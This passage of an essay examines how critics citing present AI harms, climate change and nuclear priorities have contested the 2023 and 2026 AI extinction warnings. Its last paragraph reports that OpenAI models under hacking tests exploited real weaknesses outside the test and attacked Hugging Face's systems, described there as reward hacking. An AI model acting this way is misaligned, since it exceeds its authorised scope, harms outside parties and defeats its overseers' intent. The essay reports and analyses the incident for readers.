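# How Arguments from Climate, Nuclear and Social-Justice Priorities Have Shaped the Public Credibility of AI Risk

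## The extinction warnings and the objection they met

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had discussed the idea since at least the early 2000s. It reached the general public in the spring of 2023, when an open letter, a famous scientist's resignation and a one-sentence statement came within ten weeks.

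Many who heard the warning called it a distraction. Some wanted attention to go to people whom AI already harms, others wanted it to go to climate change or nuclear weapons, and some suspected the AI companies of changing the subject. Critics have kept raising the objection since, including during the new round of warnings in autumn 2026. It is hard to say whether the objection has made the risk less credible, partly because people confuse several different objections and several different kinds of belief.

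### March to May 2023

The first warning came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. If the laboratories would not stop, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and the number of signatories later passed 31,000.

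Within nine days, researchers whose work the letter cites had criticized it. One was Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google and co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models. She complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserved serious attention. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made the same reply at more length and listed harms including discrimination, misinformation and environmental degradation. Both sides had therefore made their main arguments two months before the more famous statement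 appeared.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider, because he had received the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this.

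Four days later, Hinton said in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, though he did not want to devalue climate change, which he called a huge risk too. His reason was that for climate change "you just stop burning carbon", whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". A climate campaigner can use the same reason to argue for putting climate first, since effort may do more good where the remedy is known. Hinton shared the letter's fear but called the pause in research it proposed "utterly unrealistic".

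His departure also drew suspicion. The week after he left, civil-society advocates wrote a coalition letter, posted on the website of the US media-policy group Free Press, complaining of former technology executives who "become fly-by-night activists even after profiting from the systems they created".

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and, like Hinton and Bengio, a Turing Award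 winner, did not sign. Most of the field's most influential leaders had not signed the March letter, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. Many of them signed this statement.

The Center for AI Safety kept the statement to 22 words so that it could unite experts who agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about what form it would take or how to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He also believed that many in the field had such fears but voiced them only in private. In the preamble, the center gave "common knowledge" as an aim, meaning that each worried expert should be able to see how many others were worried too.

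The March signatories had asked companies to stop doing something, but the one-sentence May statement committed nobody to anything. That made it easy for chief executives to sign and for critics to doubt. It was also so short that it did not explain how AI might kill everyone or show that its signatories cared about damage already under way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did call it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the statement itself did not mention them.

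### The missing climate

The drafters showed readers how seriously they took AI by setting it beside pandemics and nuclear war. They also invited readers to check the comparison, which left out climate change, the first global threat that comes to mind for many people. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called climate change "notable in its absence". In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to "putting existential AI risk on the same level as climate change and pandemics", without noting that the statement had mentioned pandemics but not climate change. Even in online discussions friendly to the statement, some people thought the omission was a mistake, while others defended it, arguing that climate change is unlikely to cause outright extinction.

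Members of the public made the same comparison. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the statement's exact wording to Americans and estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It also asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of the 342 people who disagreed wrote that other priorities mattered more. This was the most common reason, and respondents often mentioned climate change although the question did not name it. The sample was small and unweighted, and people may have found their reasons after forming their opinions.

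The word "alongside" makes these answers harder to interpret. One person may take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, another that AI belongs in roughly the same class, and another only that governments should include AI among the risks they address. Rethink Priorities itself raised this ambiguity. Someone who answers "disagree" may be rejecting only the strongest reading, and can still believe that AI poses a risk and support doing something about it.

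### The camps and their vocabulary

AI safety advocates work mainly to prevent catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. AI ethics advocates work mainly on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation, misinformation and pollution, and on the power of the companies responsible. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, regards the difference as mostly one of emphasis, and the quarrel as a competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources. He counts himself largely on the safety side. He advises against the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

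Climate and nuclear campaigners enter the argument when somebody ranks AI beside or above the older emergencies they work on, as Hinton and the May signatories did.

Many people belong to more than one camp. Bill McKibben, probably the best-known climate campaigner in the United States, signed the extinction statement. So did the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, one of the researchers who objected to the March letter's use of their work, had argued that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make such dangers worse. The policy scholar Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, declined to choose between present harms and uncertain future hazards. In VentureBeat's *Former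 White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she cited a working group whose members held that both "warrant urgent attention".

Views can also differ within an organisation. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, covers nuclear weapons, climate change and AI together. On the day of the May statement, its writer Sara Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept releasing a technology that frightened them so much. A week later the editor in chief, John Mecklin, was more welcoming, saying in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's downsides seriously.

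Some of the disagreement comes from the word "existential". In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the term for outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Extinction risk is the narrower term, since humanity could survive and still lose its prospects for good. Because the test is whether humanity could recover, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as "endurable", although Bostrom called it extremely horrible and conceded that it might be "a local terminal risk for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups". Advocates for such groups have reason to dislike a scale that classes their destruction as endurable.

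One argument for treating extinction as special comes from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Extinction would take away every later generation as well as the present one. Fear of AI and longtermism are separate positions, though critics often treat them as one, and Vice attributed a longtermist outlook to the March letter. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can fear it for the sake of people now alive, and a longtermist can judge the risk from AI to be small and work on pandemics.

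### What the distraction claim asserts

The distraction claim is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI takes attention, money or political effort from more deserving problems. It comes in three forms:

- Other harms of AI deserve the attention. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argued in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that hypothetical dangers draw the public and regulators away from "the concrete harms of AI today".
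- Other global threats deserve the attention. One person who took part in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote that "AI resources should be diverted to climate change and social movements".
- The people who give the warning intend it to divert attention. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, wrote that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from practices such as data theft and profligate energy use, a remark that Goudarzi quoted in the *Bulletin*.

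Speakers mix these arguments freely. Luccioni made all of them in a few sentences to Vice, saying that climate change and pandemics are hurting millions of people now, that AI companies have questions to answer about data consent and false information, and that the extinction talk is "a misdirection of public attention".

The objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that bias or climate change deserves the attention more. This claim judges which problem is worse and assumes that attention is scarce, so that coverage of extinction displaces coverage of other causes. Even a sincere warning could have that effect, but it would not if alarm about future AI made people more interested in what AI does today. The second claim is that the warnings are a deliberate diversion. This is a claim about motive, and proof that concern about bias and climate had grown since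 2023 would not refute it, because an attempt to distract can fail. Proof of a bad motive would not change the size of the risk, since a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit.

### Believing, ranking and trusting

"Credibility" covers three things that polls and commentators often fail to separate: how likely people think the risk is, how high they rank it among problems, and how far they trust those who warn of it. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that some of the "doom-mongers" had a credibility problem, in this case one of trust, because critics thought industry leaders were talking up the threat to look both all-powerful and responsible. LeCun's refusal to sign may have affected estimates of likelihood more than trust, since it showed the public that leading scientists disagreed.

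Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that the median American estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century was 15%. It also estimates that 68% of adults worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The 15% figure is shaky, because estimates varied enormously and the most common was around 1%. Even so, many people seem to think AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction without worrying much about it day to day.

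An engineer who builds flood defences might think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI destroys humanity in her children's lifetime. She might still spend the next million pounds of public money on sea walls, because the water is already rising and she knows that walls hold it back. She might also suspect that the chief executives who signed the May statement want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. She can believe in the risk, rank it below climate change and distrust the executives without contradicting herself. Proof that the executives were sincere would remove her suspicion but might not change how she would spend the money.

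## The social-justice case: people are being harmed now

Scholars who study the social effects of AI made the distraction claim well before the warnings of 2023. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment in *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already in use. Kate Crawford, who studies AI and society, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, had helped to organize four White House workshops on AI that year. They came away worried because hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI, yet nobody had an agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on the people it was used on.

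Crawford and Calo wrote that people who worried about AI's social effects usually followed the law and industry rules, designed products around users' values, or conducted thought experiments, such as imagining a machine that destroys humanity. They called all three approaches valuable, including the thought experiments, but insufficient even in combination. They wanted researchers from many disciplines to add a "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's effects on everyone concerned, from its conception to its regulation.

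One of their examples shows what this could add. In a 2015 study, a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though they were at high risk. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who required further care. The program learned from those records and so treated patients with asthma as safe. Someone who knew the hospital's routine could have predicted the mistake.

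Other academics shared the concern. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. Many felt that the dominant stories about AI, including those about superintelligence, distracted the public from what the technology could actually do. The researchers did not test whether the stories had this effect.

On 31 March 2023, nine days after the pause letter, Bender, Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, replied with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They argued that such talk exaggerates what AI can do, which leads people to trust a chatbot's output too readily, and that it makes the machine seem responsible for what its makers do.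 "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. A summary accompanying the statement lists their priorities for regulation as transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

In June the editors of *Nature* took the same side in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that it is constructive to discuss actual risks seriously and act to contain them. Crawford and Calo had called such thought experiments valuable in *Nature* seven years earlier.

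Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender wrote the fullest version of this argument for a general audience in August 2023. They revised it for print in Scientific American the next year as *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Together, these critics argue that AI is already doing documented damage, that the damage falls mostly on people with little power, and that ways to prevent it exist. They conclude that lawmakers should spend their limited time on these harms.

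### Arrests and risk scores

Hanna and Bender begin their list of harms with wrongful arrests. Police give face-recognition software a picture of an unknown suspect, and it searches a database for similar faces. The closest match may be someone else who looks like the suspect. A match can therefore suggest whom to investigate, but officers need other evidence to make an arrest.

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face-recognition match, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who denies wrongdoing. Osorio says in his complaint that the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*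 (2026).

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is suing for $10 million (ABC News, 2026, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*). In 2023, Florida police relied on a software match to arrest Richard Dillon, who told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. He was later cleared.

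CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June 2026, reports over a dozen such arrests in the United States in recent years. The true figure is probably higher, since defendants who never learn that software identified them have no reason to complain about it. Even so, the known victims are few for so large a country, so anyone who uses these cases to argue that present harms should take priority is relying on how badly each person was wronged.

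The investigative newsroom ProPublica examined software that American judges use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Crawford and Calo reported that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Both statements can be true. Statisticians have shown that if two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect score cannot have the same meaning for both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and the defendants have little say.

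Crawford and Calo conceded that AI will not necessarily make worse decisions than people do, and that engineers hope to use it to reduce prejudice. A biased score might still improve on a more biased judge. They objected that institutions were introducing such systems without checking whether they improved on human decisions.

Hanna and Bender's much longer list includes deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They also describe the repetitive, often traumatic and badly paid work of contractors who label data to make chatbots safer. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Osorio's lawsuit has produced dates, documents and a ruling, but pollution of the "information ecosystem", another of their concerns, is much harder to measure.

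### "Existential" for whom?

Some of these critics object to the word "existential" as well as to the forecast. When Hinton left Google, he said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired her in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalized people, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

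Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, had herself organized Google employees against a military contract. She told the magazine in May 2023 that she found Hinton's remark "stunning". She said present harms fall hardest on black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and she heard Hinton's words as "Those aren't existential to me."

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face recognition, calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded". When asked about extinction, she has said the "x-risk" she worries about is being excoded. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, all falsely arrested because of AI, and warns that nobody is immune.

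Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, responded to the 2023 extinction statement by asking why something had to be an existential risk "in order to matter". In a tweet quoted by Vice, she said she was puzzled by the need to save the world when one could "just help the next person".

Whittaker and Buolamwini, unlike Bostrom, use "existential" for a threat to somebody's life or livelihood. AI could pose both kinds of threat, so the two uses are compatible. Raji goes further and rejects the idea that a problem must rank among the worst disasters before people act on it.

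Whittaker also complained that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks at Google. She said the people who raised concrete concerns earliest were generally women, particularly women of colour, and that the public had ignored them and then listened to "the father". Her complaint gives people a reason to resent how Hinton became the voice of AI danger, but it does not show that he was wrong about the danger.

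### Remedies, and the time to pass them

It is fairly clear what to do about many present harms, whereas Hinton had said that for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. A committee of New Jersey lawmakers has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

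Buolamwini points to Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over allegations that it collected face data without people's consent. Whittaker puts her hopes in privacy laws and labour organizing. She told the news site Context that meaningful regulation will come from the people most at risk "building power and making demands".

A rule can still fail if nobody enforces it. If Osorio's complaint is accurate, Florence already had the right policy when a detective ignored it. The threat of a lawsuit may be the most important remedy in his case. It depends on judges applying old constitutional protections and takes up no time in Congress.

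The critics' worry about limited attention makes more sense for legislation and small public agencies. Hanna and Bender complain that the AI executives who met President Biden in the summer of 2023 made "toothless" voluntary commitments that hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of naming real ones.

In March 2024 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and Public Citizen wrote to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about the government's new AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the signatories were responding to the focus of some in industry and government on speculative "existential" risks. They insisted that work on theoretical risks must begin with the ways AI is harming people now. A new institute has to decide what to study first, so the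 campaign could influence its agenda.

Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, feared that apocalyptic predictions would take time and political energy away from more immediate concerns and "smother the momentum" people needed to deal with them. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which ethicists blamed journalists too, for inviting predictions of distant disasters.

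A 2025 Brookings article, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, made a milder version of this argument. Policymakers had paid less attention to existential risk at that year's Paris summit than at earlier international meetings, and the article described this as a welcome change because resources were increasingly limited. It recommended spending "the bulk" of time and energy on more urgent risks, but also called it crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat.

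None of these writers measured how much attention the talk of extinction had taken from other harms.

### Lazar, Howard and Narayanan on power

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI education group fast.ai and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a more careful argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the same day as that year's extinction statement. They granted that recent progress had perhaps raised the probability that a future system would "go rogue and wipe out humanity". But they doubted that preventing this belonged among the world's priorities, which they thought should be both important and urgent.

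They began with the phrase "extinction from AI", which suggested to them a machine acting on its own. They argued that if a rogue AI could do something terrible, a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do it first. If AI became good enough at biology to design a dangerous virus, a person could ask for one immediately, whereas an AI acting alone would also need the goal of making one and a way to evade its supervisors.

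This works well for weapons but less well for a disaster nobody would choose, such as people gradually losing control of machines. A government could catch every would-be terrorist and still face that problem.

Lazar and colleagues then asked who would gain from the usual remedies. They thought the greatest risks of a technology had historically come from people who used it to accumulate wealth and power, and that AI executives were best placed to do so. Regulation aimed at future rogue systems might strengthen those executives' position. A government that followed the executives' advice could then increase this danger while preparing for the less likely one of rogue AI.

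Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. If the signatories instead shared Lazar and colleagues' suspicion that runaway AI was some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first.

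These alternatives leave out someone who expects dangerous systems in five or ten years, which is too far off to justify closing every data centre today but soon enough that governments should start preparing. Lazar and colleagues endorsed the precautionary principle and wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones. They asked, "Why would we have any confidence" about controlling future AI if society will not do the hard work of dealing with the harms it already has?

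They also asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for creating "god-like AI". Crawford and Calo had similarly complained in 2016 that the usual design methods start from the assumption that a system will go ahead, and offer little help in deciding whether anyone should build it. A person terrified of extinction could agree with them on this. People who make the social-justice case sometimes want much stricter limits on AI companies than the companies themselves propose in their warnings.

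### The argument in September 2026

Bender and Hanna expanded their case into a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. Bender was still making the distraction claim in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" while ignoring environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

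In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk joined others in Silicon Valley in urging a slowdown in AI development. Within a week, Natasha Lennard, a columnist at the news site The Intercept, replied in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). She wrote that the warnings might be hype to attract investors, but that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

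Many critics in 2023 had accused the signatories of bad faith, which is hard to prove. Lennard shrewdly makes the easier case that the warnings have a bad effect.

Her examples of neglected harms have also changed. She now stresses data centres and "AI war machines", and singles out Musk and Alex Karp, head of the data and defence company Palantir. Both subjects had come up before. Whittaker's 2017 protest at Google was against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and critics of the 2023 statement had mentioned AI's consumption of resources. But a whole town can see and oppose a data centre, whereas wrongful arrests and biased scores affect particular people, many of whom never learn the reason for the automated decision against them.

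Lennard strengthens the claim about attention by observing that the executives spoke just as a "cross-political consensus" was forming against AI's existing harms. She points to mass opposition to data centres and to bans on AI in classrooms. On her account, the warnings threaten to divert a movement that already exists, whereas Crawford and Calo had been trying to start one among researchers. The timing is suggestive, but it fits other explanations. Executives may have become more alarmed because AI had become more powerful, and the same progress may have brought the data centres that people were protesting.

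In 2023, Lazar and colleagues had said that people who truly feared the next systems would shut down their data centres. The chief executives were now asking for a slowdown, which was more than the one-sentence statement had asked of them but much less than a shutdown.

### If extinction were likely

Much of this case would stand even if extinction were likely. Osorio should not have gone to jail, and a judge should be able to say so, whatever AI does in 2040. Raji's point that a harm need not be existential to deserve a remedy would also hold, as would the claim that the burden falls on people with little power. The demand that builders answer for what they build would be even stronger if their systems could kill everyone.

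Lazar and colleagues' warning about concentrated power would also hold. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, whoever controls it will have extraordinary power over everyone else in the meantime. The argument that governments should learn by dealing with present harms would hold too, if there is time to learn and the lessons carry over. Officials learn something about supervising AI when they make police check facial-recognition matches, but they may not learn how to supervise a system cleverer than they are.

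The conclusion that lawmakers should put present harms first holds only if extinction is very unlikely, far off, or something they can't make less likely. A legislator with time for one AI bill might think there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills all eight billion people, and that a bill on AI laboratories would reduce that chance by a hundredth. On these invented figures, the bill would save 80,000 lives on average, far more than the number of people a rule on arrest warrants could keep out of jail in a year. If she puts the chance at one in ten billion, the average falls to less than a hundredth of one life, and she should choose the warrant rule. She should also choose it if she thinks the laboratory bill would achieve nothing.

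Price and Connelly, who both have ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in their reply to *Nature* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They thought the journal's editors lacked the expertise to be confident that the risk was improbable enough. A critic can fairly reply that nobody has good figures for this calculation, and that large enough guesses can be used to justify neglecting almost any living person.

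Several of the 2023 critics did express that confidence. Hanna and Bender wrote of a "fantasy of all-powerful machines" and compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. That comparison fits the systems of late 2026 poorly. *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (Wink, 2026) summarizes their book as arguing that most hopes and fears about AI rest on enthusiasm that will come to nothing.

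Whittaker said there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's warning was about machines more intelligent than people, which need not be conscious. The argument about unplugging matters more, because it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time and being able to act. Schneier made a similar assumption when he cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to arrive gradually enough for people to change course.

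Lennard's argument depends less on any forecast, since she can say that executives should answer for their data centres and weapons even if their fears are justified. But calling their warnings a "distraction" implies that the warnings get more attention than they deserve, and a warning's convenience doesn't show how much attention it deserves. If the executives are right about the danger, the public would have good reason both to listen to them and to keep protesting about the data centres.

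## The environmental case: climate change is the proven emergency

Environmentalists object to the extinction warnings on the grounds that climate change is measured and under way, whereas extinction by AI is conjecture. Many add that building AI makes climate change worse, and that warnings about future AI hide the damage AI does now. Some also accuse AI companies of using the promise that a future AI will solve the climate crisis as an excuse to pollute now. The same writers often make all these complaints, but only the first is a reason to doubt the extinction risk itself.

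### "More urgent" than climate change

Hinton hedged when he said in May 2023 that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, but the press did not always keep the hedge. Fortune (2023) introduced his remark by saying that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare to A.I.", and quoted his caveats afterwards.

Hinton's reason was that climate change has a known remedy. If people stop burning carbon, he told Reuters, "eventually things will be okay". Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a critical book about OpenAI, has since told the climate news outlet Drilled that the world has plenty of solutions to climate change but lacks the political will and global cooperation to use them. The lack of a known remedy makes AI a harder problem in one respect, but that does not make it more urgent.

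Shortly before the British government's AI summit in autumn 2023, Hassabis said that the world must treat AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis. He suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

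Campaigners were asking environmental activists to join protests about AI, sometimes on the grounds that its risks were "worse than climate change". Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, disliked this comparison. In *The messy landscape of artificial intelligence ethics and risk*, Bradbrook (2024) asked what "worse" meant, citing a suggestion by the climate scientist Johan Rockström that climate change could kill half of humanity. She suspected that people who called AI worse were thinking, perhaps subconsciously, about who would die, since climate change mostly kills the poor while AI might also kill rich white people.

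Her suspicion resembles Whittaker's complaint that Hinton did not count threats to other people as existential. The bias she suspects may explain why some people find AI more frightening. But extinction would also kill everyone in the global south, and eight billion deaths are more than four billion, so someone without that bias could still call extinction worse.

### Measured harm and forecast harm

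Luccioni, the Hugging Face climate researcher who had objected to the extinction statement, gave a TED talk later in 2023 titled *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*. She began with an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. She said that nobody, including her, knew what would happen in 10 or 20 years, but that "some pretty nasty things" were already happening, and she asked her audience to talk about those.

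The environmental writer Margi Prideaux made a fuller version of this argument in October 2026, after floods in Nepal. At a monthly gathering of her neighbours, some had friends in the flooded region whom nobody could reach, while others crowded round a phone to read that AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) replied that climate change already has "an enormous empirical record". She cited economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a calculation of 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of the ways climate change kills.

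Prideaux traced the 10% figure to a survey of 272 AI experts about "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030. An event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a financial threshold that climate change already meets. The experts gave many kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level, but the researchers did not ask them about extinction. The rumour may have started elsewhere, but Prideaux is right that a $100 billion loss is nothing like the end of humanity.

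It galled Prideaux that people accepted this threshold for AI after decades of demanding ever more proof from climate scientists. Her complaint about the public is fair, but if it was wrong to ignore climate scientists until the damage was plain, it would also be wrong to ignore AI researchers until the harm from AI is plain. She does accept that AI poses some risk of extinction, and writes that it "rolls my gut".

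Climate change is proven to kill people and ruin them. The claim that it could kill everyone is a forecast, like the claim that AI could, and few climate scientists make it. Anyone who puts climate first because its damage is certain is therefore comparing a proven harm with possible extinction from AI, and still has to decide how to weigh certainty against scale.

Environmentalists themselves once asked the public to act on a forecast. When McKibben published *The End of Nature* in 1989, most of the damage from warming lay ahead. But those forecasts rested on physics that scientists had understood for decades, and researchers could check them against temperature records. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a machine smarter than people would behave. This is a good reason to be less sure about AI than about climate change, but it does not show that the danger from AI is small.

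### The case against imminent AGI

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, the philosophers and computer scientists Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) respond to the wave of warnings that began that September. They argue that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse "should be minuscule", but that the race to build advanced AI could bring irreversible climate change closer.

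They start from the premise that the danger is significant only if companies will soon achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. They then examine an influential paper by Alan Chan and a team that includes Hinton and Bengio. The team observes that AI already does much of AI research. They predict that it will do all of it by 2028 and then improve itself so quickly that it soon surpasses people.

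Hattiangadi and colleagues object that the paper does not specify rigorously what kind of progress would lead to this result. AI improves through better chips, data, designs and training environments, and any of these could become a bottleneck. Progress may also depend on a conceptual discovery in cognitive science that nobody has yet made. They write that no one can give a precise roadmap to AGI because no one knows how to build it, and they ask why machines should be able to work this out if the people who made them cannot.

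The point about bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt the date of 2028. An AI system that writes excellent code may still be poor at deciding which research is worth doing. But the argument shows at most that fast progress is uncertain, while Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible. A reader who sees a 90% chance that some bottleneck will hold AI back for the next ten years must still accept a 10% chance that none will. To lower that 10% to "minuscule", she would need evidence that a particular bottleneck exists and that researchers cannot get round it.

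The lack of a roadmap is also weaker evidence than it seems. Engineers train a modern AI system on huge amounts of data and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities one by one, and the results have often included abilities that nobody planned in detail. Machines can also discover things their makers do not know. *A human environmentalism* (McKibben, 2026) describes a joint letter in which prominent mathematicians protested that AI was solving the problems on which their profession is built. The people who trained those systems could not have supplied the proofs. Success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, because a proof is usually easier to check than a new idea about intelligence. Still, the example counts against any general rule that machines cannot find what people have failed to find.

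The argument also depends heavily on the word "soon". If AGI is 30 years away, the warnings of 2026 are wrong about the date, but today's children would still face the danger.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing the models on a set of hacking tasks. It had trained them to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. When the models met tasks that seemed impossible, they exploited real weaknesses in software outside the test. News reports said the models had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues call this misleading because the models have no intentions and cannot be held to account, and they hold OpenAI wholly responsible. In their view the models were "reward hacking", which means doing a task in a way the designers did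 not intend, and which they say even a robot vacuum cleaner can do.

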